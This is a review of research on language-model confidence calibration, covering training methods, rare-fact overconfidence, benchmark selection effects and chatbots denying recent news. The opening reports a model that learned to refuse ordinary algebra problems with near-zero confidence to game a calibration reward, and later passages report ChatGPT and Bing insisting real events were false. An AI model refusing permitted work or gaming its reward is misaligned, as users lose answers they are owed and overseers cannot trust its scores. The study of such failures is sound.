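Training the model for accuracy first and confidence second, instead of both together, caused a different failure. The model learned to refuse ordinary algebra problems and state 0.3% or 0.5% confidence. These confidence levels were almost perfectly calibrated because a refusal is never the right answer.

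### Rewarding calibration on mathematics

The simplest of these training methods is reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), from *Beyond Binary Rewards* by Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025). The model answers and then states its confidence s. If o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = o - (s - o)^2$$

A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected penalty is

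$$p(1-s)^2 + (1-p)s^2 = (s-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

which is smallest when s = p. The best policy is to state the true probability, and the first term of the reward keeps the model from giving bad answers with low confidence.

That holds for the questions in training. The formula doesn't reward accurate confidence on other questions, so whether calibration transfers to them depends on what the model learned in order to earn the reward. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training two models from Cohere, of 7 and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. It compared RLCR with a method introduced in the paper.

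Their method, CALIBER, trains a model to state its confidence twice, once before it starts reasoning and again after it has answered. Suppose the model solves a problem in 4 of 8 attempts. The target for the first figure is 50% on every attempt, because the model has seen only the problem. The target for the second is 100% on the four right attempts and 0% on the four wrong ones, because the model now has an answer to assess. The results below use the second figure. GPQA has graduate-level science questions with four options, TriviaQA has quiz questions, and SimpleQA has short questions about obscure facts. "Before" refers to the same model after it had learned only the response format, and the accuracy is that of the CALIBER model.

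| Model and test | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE, RLCR | ECE, CALIBER | AUROC before | AUROC, RLCR | AUROC, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 78% | 0.208 | 0.092 | 0.028 | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.806 |
| 7B, GPQA | 38% | 0.419 | 0.149 | 0.093 | 0.584 | 0.601 | 0.585 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 63% | 0.276 | 0.161 | 0.082 | 0.763 | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 5% | 0.720 | 0.546 | 0.296 | 0.592 | 0.655 | 0.669 |
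| 30B, mathematics | 82% | 0.137 | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.609 | 0.807 | 0.797 |
| 30B, GPQA | 58% | 0.248 | 0.130 | 0.025 | 0.626 | 0.618 | 0.731 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 57% | 0.298 | 0.144 | 0.111 | 0.597 | 0.808 | 0.857 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 5% | 0.887 | 0.437 | 0.399 | 0.583 | 0.670 | 0.673 |

Training on mathematics alone clearly improved calibration on questions that have little to do with mathematics, but the error remained larger on those questions than on mathematics, except for the larger model on GPQA. The 7B model's ECE on GPQA fell by more than three quarters, but its AUROC did not change. Its confidence on science questions had fallen overall, without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones any better than before.

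Ordinary training, which rewards only right answers, made calibration worse. It raised the 30B model's ECE from 0.248 to 0.400 on GPQA and from 0.298 to 0.418 on TriviaQA, and the model's AUROC on both was about 0.5 afterward.

One of the other methods in the comparison, a simplified version of CoCA, shows how little a good score in training can mean. With the 30B model it had an ECE of 0.023 on mathematics, almost the best of all, but an AUROC of 0.508. Its accuracy and ECE on the four test sets fit a model that states about 80% confidence whatever the question:

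| Test | Accuracy | Gap from a constant 80.5% | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 82.8% | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| GPQA | 61.4% | 0.191 | 0.190 |
| TriviaQA | 62.1% | 0.184 | 0.183 |
| SimpleQA | 4.9% | 0.756 | 0.756 |

A constant suits mathematics, because it happens to match the model's accuracy there. It fails everywhere else by however much the accuracy differs.

This is not a fair test of CoCA, however, because Finlay and colleagues left out its separate rewards for confidence and answer to keep the comparison uniform. Li and colleagues had found that separating these rewards matters outside mathematics. Such comparisons generally favour the method whose inventors run them. The evidence for RLCR is more convincing because both groups tested it as a rival to their own method and still found that it carried over to other tasks. In Li and colleagues' version, RLCR's AUROC was 0.85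 on mathematics and 0.67 on both code and factual questions.

CALIBER's advantage over a near-identical method also appeared mainly outside mathematics. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two confidence targets, the 7B model's ECE fell slightly on mathematics, from 0.028 to 0.024, but rose on all three other test sets, including from 0.082 to 0.128 on TriviaQA. They ​chose the best checkpoint from each training run by its scores on the mathematics test, so those scores are slightly optimistic. They did not use the other three sets to choose checkpoints.

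### Agreement, entropy and early stopping

All these methods need problems with answers that a program can check. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) instead uses agreement between samples, which needs no marked answers.

BASC estimates how often a model would repeat its answer to a question, and in use the model needs to answer only once. The estimate starts from a score, which can be the answer's token probability or the output of a small predictor that reads the model's internal activity and has learned to predict agreement. To convert scores into agreement rates, BASC uses comparisons between two sampled answers to the same question. If a model gives an answer 70% of the time, a second sample has a 70% chance of matching it. One comparison shows only whether two samples agree, but averaging hundreds of comparisons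 from answers with similar scores gives the agreement rate at that score. BASC fits a rising step curve to these comparisons and uses it to convert each new answer's score into an agreement rate.

The researchers tested nine reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters. To test transfer, they fitted the method on one dataset or group of languages and used it on another.

| Method | Mathematics, same set | Mathematics, other set | Question answering, same set | Question answering, other set |
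|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, uncorrected | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| BASC on token probability | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| BASC with a learned predictor | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |
| Agreement among 100 samples | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 |

On mathematics, the simpler version's expected calibration error (ECE) tripled when the dataset changed, leaving it worse than no correction. The learned predictor's error doubled, leaving it barely better than the uncorrected probabilities. It kept a clear lead on question answering and across languages, where its ECE was 0.076 against 0.135. Sampling each question 100 times stayed just as well calibrated after the transfer because that method has no fitted part, but it takes a lot of compute per answer.

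When the dataset did not change, the predictor's AUROC was 0.685, against 0.655 for token probability, so most of BASC's benefit was in calibration rather than ranking. Under the three kinds of shift, its average Brier score, which reflects both, was 0.170 against 0.204. As with other methods based on agreement, a weakness of BASC is that a model that repeats the same mistake looks reliable.

CALM, the method in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, changes the model during fine-tuning instead of correcting its confidence afterwards. It solves two optimization problems at once. The inner problem is ordinary training, which fits the model to the right answers. The outer problem adjusts a separate scale and shift for each vocabulary token to spread the probabilities more evenly over the possible answers to held-out questions. This spread (entropy) can be computed without knowing the right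 answers. The inner problem prevents the outer one from making every answer equally likely.

The researchers fine-tuned four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers, and tested them on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and other subjects. They also ran a version where the training and test questions came from the same collection.

| Model | No correction | Temperature, other data | CALM, other data | Temperature, same collection | CALM, same collection |
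|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.105 | 0.022 | 0.175 |
| Vicuna | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 0.059 | 0.086 |
| Mistral | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.082 | 0.056 | 0.253 |

A single temperature calibrated every model better than CALM when it was fitted on questions like those in the test. When the questions differed, CALM did better on three of the four models, and the transferred temperature left two models worse calibrated than they were with no adjustment. CALM improved calibration most on Mistral, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 60% to 52%. Repeated runs on Llama and Mistral varied enough that their exact figures deserve some caution.

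A second test used free-form answers throughout and changed only the trivia dataset. CALM's average calibration error was 0.067, compared with 0.085 for models without calibration training, but all the other training methods made calibration worse.

### How much of the loss comes from the change of task?

Most of these comparisons change the difficulty along with the task. CALIBER's 7B model was right on 78% of the mathematics problems and 38% of GPQA. Models tend to be overconfident on hard questions even when the subject is familiar, so the model's higher ECE on GPQA could come from the difficulty of the questions or from the unfamiliar task.

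*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a pair of experiments that come closer to separating the two, though this was not their purpose. Both tested Llama3-8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. In one, the model was fine-tuned on other questions from ARC-Challenge, and in the other on the easier questions of ARC-Easy, so the test is equally hard in both cases and only the training differs.

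With ordinary fine-tuning, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.172 after training on ARC-Challenge and 0.183 after training on ARC-Easy, a difference of about one percentage point. The model was badly overconfident in both cases.

Their method gave a different result. They had noticed that calibration was best early in fine-tuning, and that further training raised accuracy a little and confidence a lot. So they saved a copy of the model at that point and penalised the final model for departing from the copy's probabilities and from how the copy grouped the answers. ECE fell to 0.036 with matching training questions, but only to 0.093 with the easier ones. Accuracy was 81% in the first case and 78% in the second, which can't account for all of the roughly six-point difference in calibration error.

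On this evidence, a change of task may not make an untreated model's calibration much worse, because it is already poor. The change matters more for a model that has had calibration training, since some of the improvement is specific to the training questions. However, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge are closely related, and calibration could degrade more on a very different subject. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, the treated model had an ECE of 0.125 and the untreated model had an ECE of 0.254.

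None of these tests uses very unfamiliar questions. TriviaQA, GPQA and ARC are public benchmarks, so a model may well have met similar or identical questions in pre-training. "Out-of-distribution" here means unlike the questions in the calibration training. The studies include nothing as unfamiliar as an open research problem or a company's unpublished procedure.

### When confidence no longer ranks the answers

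An engineer with enough marked answers can repair miscalibration by rescaling the model's confidence, as long as right answers still tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. On SimpleQA, for example, CALIBER's 30B model was far too confident (ECE 0.399), but its confidence still tended to be higher on right answers (AUROC 0.673).

*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reported a case in which almost no calibration survived. The system it studied answers medical questions and consults a library of documents only when the model's confidence is low. The model was Qwen2.5-32B, and its confidence was the gap between the probabilities of its first and second choices.

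| Benchmark | Accuracy without documents | Accuracy with documents | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exam) | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.781 |
| MMLU-Pro (health and biology) | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.891 |
| MedXpertQA (specialist questions) | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.506 |

Confidence was a good guide on the two benchmarks where documents made little difference, but no better than chance on the specialist questions, where documents helped most. Four other confidence measures did no better in a test on 200 of these specialist questions, with AUROCs from 0.39 to 0.52. Agreement among five samples had an AUROC of 0.52, because the model tended to repeat the same wrong answer.

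Some of those figures are below 0.5, which would mean that wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than right ones, but the evidence for that is weak. She and colleagues give three different AUROCs for their main measure on MedXpertQA (0.506, 0.45 and 0.391), and the lowest comes from the 200-question test. With only about 30 right answers in a sample of that size, chance alone moves the AUROC by about 0.06 either way.

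Guessing also explains part of the failure. MedXpertQA has ten options, so a model that knew nothing would still get 10% right. If the model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random, then

$$k + \frac{1-k}{10} = 0.148$$

which gives k ≈ 0.053. Only about 36% of its right answers would come from knowledge, and the others would be lucky guesses that no measure of confidence could tell from unlucky ones. Even a model that knew exactly when it was guessing would have an AUROC of only 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. The observed 0.506 is still well below that.

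She and colleagues then tried five ways of correcting the confidence after the fact, and the best raised the AUROC from 0.506 to 0.507. Temperature scaling could not have raised it either, because it keeps the answers in the same order and the AUROC depends only on that order. An engineer with marked answers could still make the average confidence match the accuracy by giving every MedXpertQA answer 15% confidence. This would be useful even though it would not identify which answers were wrong, because the system would then consult the documents every time, which was the best policy that She and colleagues found for these questions.

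### Reweighting old answers

One of the five corrections used density ratios, the weights with which an engineer can recalibrate on old marked answers when the mix of questions has changed. The density ratio of a question x is

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

or how much more common questions like x have become. Nobody can compute this directly for text. Instead, the engineer mixes equal numbers of old and new questions and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives an old question a 75% probability of being new, its ratio is 0.75/0.25 = 3, and its marked answer counts three times when the engineer refits the confidence.

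Such weights work only if the right answers have not changed and the old set contains every kind of new question. Where some kinds are rare in the old set, a few marked answers carry most of the weight, and the size of the old set becomes misleading. The usual measure of how many equally weighted answers the set is worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If 10 of 1,000 old answers have a weight of 50 and the rest have a weight of 0.5, the set is only about as informative as 39 equally weighted answers.

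She and colleagues inverted the ratio, which is less usual, so that a high value marked a new question that resembled the MedQA questions, and they trusted the model's confidence more on those. On MedXpertQA, nearly all the questions looked about equally unlike MedQA, so the ratio could not sort them, and the AUROC was 0.503. On MMLU-Pro, the adjustment lowered the AUROC from 0.891 to 0.160. How unusual a question looks is evidently a poor guide to whether the model will get it right.

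### Larger models

The largest model in the 2026 studies of calibration training has 30 billion parameters. The closest evidence for much larger models comes from a test by She and colleagues, in which five Chinese models with 229 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters answered 200 questions from each medical benchmark and rated their certainty from 1 to 5. The test did not include the calibration training described above.

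| Model | MedQA accuracy | MedQA AUROC | MedXpertQA accuracy | MedXpertQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.5% | 0.869 | 57.5% | 0.614 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.0% | 0.842 | 45.0% | 0.538 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87.0% | 0.815 | 31.0% | 0.532 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.0% | 0.542 | 41.0% | 0.408 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.0% | 0.461 | 30.5% | 0.493 |

Three of the models ranked their answers well on the licensing exam but much less well on the specialist questions. The other two were near chance on both. Lucky guesses explain much less here than they did for the smaller model. By the same reasoning as before, a model with DeepSeek's 41% accuracy could reach an AUROC of about 0.92 if it always gave its guesses lower confidence than its other answers.

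The MedQA figures are less reliable than they look, because DeepSeek's AUROC is based on only 8 wrong answers and Qwen's on 11. The five-point confidence scale also hides differences, since a model that rates every answer 5 gets an AUROC of exactly 0.5, even if its ratings would have varied on a finer scale. The MedXpertQA results are based on many more right and wrong answers, and even the highest AUROC, Qwen's 0.614, makes confidence a weak guide to which answers need checking.

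The test covered no model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and it measured ranking but not ECE. It therefore can't show how overconfident the five models were on the specialist questions, or whether training like CALIBER's would improve the ranking in models of this size.

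## Are models overconfident about rare and obscure facts?

Questions about rare facts can pose the same task as questions about well-known ones, such as naming a film's director, but the answers appear much less often in the model's training data. The model stays calibrated on rare facts if its confidence falls as much as its accuracy.

### Measuring rarity

The most direct measure of rarity is how often a fact appears in the training text. Developers seldom release that text, so researchers use substitutes. Some count monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Others count the facts listed for the subject in Wikidata, a public database, or the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject of the question and the answer.

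These substitutes are rough. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compared page views with the probability that 22 open models gave to each name on its own. The rank correlation averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85, where 1 means the two measures put the names in the same order. Papers also define "rare" differently. *SpanUQ* (2026) uses fewer than 10,000 page views a month, while *Beyond Questions* (2026) uses fewer than 20 Wikidata statements, a definition that 62% of its entities meet.

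Two studies from 2023 found that models answer less accurately about rarer facts. Kandpal and colleagues measured rarity by how often the relevant knowledge appears in training text. Mallen and colleagues used Wikipedia page views and tested models on PopQA, a set of questions they generated from Wikidata entries.

Facts about a well-known subject can still be obscure. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models who performed various songs. For all six, the number of articles mentioning both the song and the performer predicted accuracy better than the popularity of either alone.

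Newer models differ in whether they are less accurate about rare entities. In *Beyond Questions*, 37% of the facts that DeepSeek V3.2 gave about the rarest entities were right, compared with 48% for the most popular. Llama 4 Scout showed no such drop (46% for the rarest and 43% for the most popular), but it gave very few of the known facts about any entity.

### Does confidence fall as well?

Models' predictions reflect some uncertainty about rare subjects. In *TailNLG*, Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues (2026) found that rare entity names had higher perplexity than common ones, meaning that models typically assigned lower probabilities to their tokens. This is weak evidence about calibration, because a model can assign a low probability to a name and still answer a question about it with confidence.

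*SpanUQ* comes closer, because it measures uncertainty in what a model writes. In biographies, the average uncertainty was 0.48 for people with few page views and 0.16 for those with many.

Models' confidence in their answers is less responsive. Ni and colleagues asked who directed films, who performed songs and where basketball players were born. The films were the most popular subjects, followed by the songs and then the players.

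| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 94% | 99% | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | Songs | 72% | 95% | 23 |
| GPT-3.5 | Basketball | 35% | 79% | 44 |
| Llama-3-8B | Films | 72% | 90% | 19 |
| Llama-3-8B | Songs | 36% | 79% | 43 |
| Llama-3-8B | Basketball | 13% | 60% | 47 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Films | 44% | 88% | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Songs | 19% | 84% | 66 |
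| Qwen2.5-32B | Basketball | 8% | 80% | 72 |

Llama's confidence was 30 points lower on the basketball questions than on the film questions, while its accuracy was 58 points lower. Qwen's confidence was only 8 points lower. The three sets of questions differ in the kind of fact they ask for, such as a director or a birthplace, as well as in rarity.

Ni and colleagues computed confidence by averaging the probabilities of the tokens in each answer, which also makes these models look more overconfident than they were. Suppose a name has three tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 40% and the other two 99% each, because the first makes the rest obvious. The average is 79%, but the model's probability for the whole name is only 0.40 × 0.99 × 0.99, or 39%.

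This can't explain why stated confidence is also too high on rare facts. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared several measures on PopQA, including P(IK), a trained predictor of whether the model will answer correctly.

| Measure | ECE, instruction models | ECE, reasoning models | AUROC, instruction models | AUROC, reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
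| Token probability of the answer | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| P(IK) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, and P(IK) was also well calibrated. Much of the information needed for calibrated confidence was therefore available, but the models' stated confidence did not reflect it.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) found the same problem in product recommendations. The researchers checked whether recommended products were in Amazon's catalogue. For users whose target items were the least popular, 28% of a Mistral model's recommendations and 40% of Claude's were in the catalogue, compared with 52% and 50% for users with the most popular targets. The models' average stated confidence hardly differed between the two groups.

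### Post-training and confident errors

Models may adjust their confidence to a fact's rarity better before post-training. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA to compare five open models before and after post-training. It counted a wrong answer as a confident error if the model's confidence, based on the geometric mean of the token probabilities, was at least 95%.

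| Model | Confident errors before | Confident errors after | Accuracy at 95%+ confidence, before | Accuracy at 95%+ confidence, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 96% | 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 97% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 97% | 89% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 97% | 89% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 96% | 77% |

Post-training made confident errors 10 to 35 times as common. It also increased the number of confident correct answers, so the last two columns are a fairer measure of the harm.

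The direction of this result is more trustworthy than the exact counts. In a separate breakdown in the paper, Qwen3-8B's confident errors rise from 92 to 924, which is a tenfold increase instead of 35-fold. The two sets of results also differ on whether post-training raised or lowered accuracy, but both show at least a tenfold rise in confident errors for every model.

Before post-training, the models were about 16 points less accurate on PopQA's rarer facts than on TriviaQA, but their ECE was only about one point higher, so their confidence was lower by about as much as their accuracy. After post-training, ECE was much higher on both question sets, and it was 5 to 7 points higher on PopQA than on TriviaQA.

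Huang and colleagues then took 500 confident errors from each model. For each error, they ranked all the tokens in the vocabulary by their probability of starting the model's answer, and found the rank of the token that begins the true answer.

| Model | Questions | Median rank of the true answer | Share in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | PopQA | 42 | 65% |
| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | 6 | 92% |
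| Qwen3-8B | PopQA | 16 | 81% |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 5 | 94% |

The model gave wrong answers with at least 95% confidence on both TriviaQA and PopQA. On TriviaQA, the true answer to these questions was often among the model's leading candidates, so the model may have learned the fact but ranked another answer higher. On PopQA, the true answer usually ranked much lower, which suggests that the model had hardly learned the fact.

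Asking the model again rarely exposes these errors. When Huang and colleagues sampled new answers with moderate randomness, Mistral repeated the same wrong answer 68% of the time and Qwen 72%. Among answers with at least 95% confidence, agreement between samples separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral and 0.52 for Qwen.

### Benchmarks of obscure facts

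Chhikara tested older models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20% | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8% | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 0.81 | 0.86 |

If nearly all the error is overconfidence, the last column is roughly each model's average confidence. It stays between 80% and 86% across the models, even though their accuracy ranges from 5% to 35%.

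The answer options that cut GPT-4o's ECE to 0.04 also raised its accuracy to 73%, so its average confidence must have been between 70% and 77%, not far from the 80% it had without options. GPT-4o looked calibrated mainly because the options made the questions easier, though the facts were just as rare, and this brought its accuracy close to its usual confidence. This is an instance of the hard-easy effect.

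Calibration training on mathematics helped CALIBER's models on SimpleQA, and it had a similar effect in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The small model in that study still got very few SimpleQA questions right, but its calibration was comparable to that of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

AA-Omniscience instead measures whether a model declines to answer when it does not know. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. One question, given as an example in *Beyond Confidence*, asks for the year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". The prompt tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

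Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, score each model with an index. If c answers are right and i are wrong out of N questions,

$$\text{index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{N}$$

Declining to answer scores zero, so answering raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. At launch in November 2025, only 3 of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8.

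The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly correct answers and questions left unanswered. The last column below is calculated from the other two and leaves out partly correct answers.

| Model at launch | Right, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Right, of answers marked right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 44% |
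| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 42% |

GPT-5 answered many questions it should have declined. Haiku declined far more often, but the answers it gave were no more reliable than GPT-5's. A low hallucination rate therefore doesn't mean that users can trust a model's answers. All three models are now at least a year old, so these figures from late 2025 are not a guide to current systems.

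### Questions chosen because models failed them

Jackson and colleagues tested their questions on models from many laboratories and used the results to make sure the final set was hard. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions released in 2025, likewise excluded questions that leading models could answer. Such screening keeps a benchmark useful as models improve, but it can make a calibrated model look overconfident.

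Suppose models A and B each answer the same 1,000 questions with 80% confidence and get 800 right, so both are perfectly calibrated. A benchmark designer then keeps only the 200 questions that A got wrong. On those, A has 80% confidence and 0% accuracy. B's accuracy depends on how many of them it also got wrong.

| B's errors among the 200 kept questions | B's accuracy on them | B's apparent overconfidence |
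|---|---|---|
| 40 (no more than chance) | 80% | 0 points |
| 100 | 50% | 30 points |
| 160 | 20% | 60 points |
| 200 (the same errors as A) | 0% | 80 points |

B itself is the same in every row. In general, if the designer keeps a share r of the questions that a calibrated model answers correctly with confidence c, and a share w of those it answers wrongly, then

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c,\ \text{kept}) = \frac{c\,r}{c\,r + (1-c)\,w}$$

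Unless confidence is exactly 0 or 1, this equals c only if r = w. When B shares half its errors with A, r is 100/800 and w is 100/200, which gives 50%.

A model released after the selection is in B's position. Models learn from much of the same text, so they probably share more errors than expected by chance, which may make newer models look overconfident too. The size of this effect on AA-Omniscience is unknown, because the designers used the models' results to make the set hard but did not simply remove every question a model could answer.

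PopQA is better evidence on this point because its questions come from database entries. This kind of selection is therefore unlikely to explain the high ECE of stated confidence on PopQA (0.59 to 0.71).

### Is it the rare subject or the familiar wrong answer?

A model that doesn't know who directed an obscure film may name a famous director. Abdallah and colleagues tested this kind of mistake with multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers to each question, and the researchers used page views to choose three to show beside the right one. Across 22 open models, confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 whether they chose an obscure or a popular option, but accuracy fell from 0.45 for the least popular choices to 0.03 for the most popular.

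Most of that fall comes from the design. The figures are from a version of the test in which all three wrong options were more popular than the right answer, so picking the most popular option was always wrong. In a more detailed breakdown, accuracy rose from 46% for the least popular choices to 57% for the middle group, then fell to 3.5% for the most popular.

A fairer comparison keeps the questions the same and changes only the wrong options. Popular wrong options did not lower average accuracy, which was 43.8% when they were all more popular than the right answer, 43.3% when they were all less popular and 42.5% when they were chosen at random. Popular wrong options did not make two of the models more overconfident either. On one of the four question sets, replacing random wrong options with popular ones lowered Llama-3-8B's ECE from 0.237 to 0.194 and Gemma-2-9B's from 0.497 to 0.447.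 Abdallah and colleagues suggest that famous names can be easy to rule out when they have no connection to the question.

Stronger models did become less accurate when the wrong options were popular rather than random. On 874 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 65% to 59%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 63% to 55%. The researchers did not report these models' confidence.

Ni and colleagues provide a more direct comparison, because the models they tested wrote their own answers. They measured how confidence in wrong answers varied with each of three kinds of popularity, holding the other two constant. These are the average rank correlations across models (six for films and songs, three for basketball).

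| Confidence in a wrong answer, compared with | Films | Songs | Basketball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles mentioning both the subject and the wrong answer | 0.26 | 0.33 | −0.03 |
| Popularity of the wrong answer | 0.19 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| Popularity of the question's subject | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

On questions about films and songs, how closely a wrong answer is associated with the subject predicts a model's confidence in it better than how rare the subject is. For example, a film's producer appears in many of the same articles as the film, and a model may name the producer as the director. A model is more likely to be wrong about a rare subject, but rarity by itself slightly lowers its confidence in the wrong answer.

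The basketball results don't fit this pattern. Few articles mention both a player and a birthplace, so there is little association to measure. GPT-3.5 kept naming the same large cities, and only 13% of its wrong answers were distinct. Models don't always fall back on something famous, though. For films and songs, the open models' wrong answers were more popular than the correct ones in 44% to 64% of cases, compared with the 50% expected for two names drawn at random from the same pool. The correlations are modest, and they don't show that familiarity causes the confidence.

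The association is still useful for spotting errors. Ni and colleagues trained a small network to recalibrate confidence, which cut average ECE from 0.356 to 0.052 but left AUROC at 0.84. When they also gave the network the number of articles mentioning both the subject and the model's answer, AUROC rose to 0.88 and ECE barely changed. When they trained the network on one kind of question and tested it on another, adding the article count raised AUROC only from 0.828 to 0.845.

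## Can a model tell that its knowledge is out of date?

On 3 January 2026, hours after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, Wired asked several AI assistants about the raid. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Wired used a version with a training cutoff of September 2024. Perplexity, which draws its answers from the web, also denied the capture and suggested that such claims came from misinformation. Claude and Google's assistant did not make this mistake, according to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

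The cutoff does not fully explain ChatGPT's answer. Two days after the raid, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism put the same question to ChatGPT, which searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in between, so CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) attributes the difference to inconsistent decisions about when to search. Marcus, who found the problem gone within hours, suspected that OpenAI had patched it. Perplexity told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which could have led it to use less computation on the answer.

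ChatGPT could also persist in such errors when shown evidence against them. *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?* (Earp, 2026) describes asking ChatGPT 5.2 why the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado had won the 2025 prize. It replied that she had not, and that people often confuse the Nobel with the European Parliament's Sakharov Prize. When Earp pasted in a New York Times passage that mentioned her Nobel, ChatGPT called the passage "factually wrong" and recommended a correction.

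The failure dates back at least to February 2023, when a user asked Microsoft's new Bing chatbot where to see a film that had come out in December 2022. *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023) describes screenshots in which Bing replied that the film was not out yet. Bing correctly gave the date as 12 February 2023, but wrote that this was before 16 December 2022. It then wrote that it was "very confident" the year was 2022 and suggested that the user's phone was faulty.

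These cases show that the failure exists, but not how common it is, because people rarely publish a model's correct answers about recent news. They also involve two kinds of gap in knowledge. The training text contains nothing about Maduro's capture, but it contains an answer to "Who is the president of Venezuela?" that may now be wrong.

### A cutoff is a blur

Developers usually give a model's cutoff as a single date, but its knowledge decreases gradually in the period before it. People keep writing about an event for years, so much of the text about the last few months before the cutoff does not exist yet when the developer collects the training data. A model may therefore have learned a lot about an event from two years before its cutoff and almost nothing about one from the final month.

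A model's published cutoff date is also unreliable. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that developers publish the date to tell users when answers may become unreliable, not to guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. The date may cover only the pre-training text, while post-training data adds some newer facts. GPT-4o, with a published cutoff of October 2023, answered that it knew of no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered that they met on 15 November. This could have been a good guess, because the press was already discussing a November visit in October. Either way, the model's answer depended on the cutoff date in its prompt.

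In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) measured models' cutoffs directly. They wrote 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven a week, and kept only those that nobody could have answered reliably before the event. For example, they asked who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. They told each model to say "I don't know" instead of speculating. They had another model grade the answers from 0 to 2, then used a statistical method to look for dates at which the average score dropped sharply.

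| Model | Developer's cutoff | Cutoff the model gave | Measured drops | Declined after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jan 2025 | Jul 2024 | Mar 2024, Jun 2024 | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 | 95% |
| Grok 4 | Nov 2024 | late 2023 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 | 77% |
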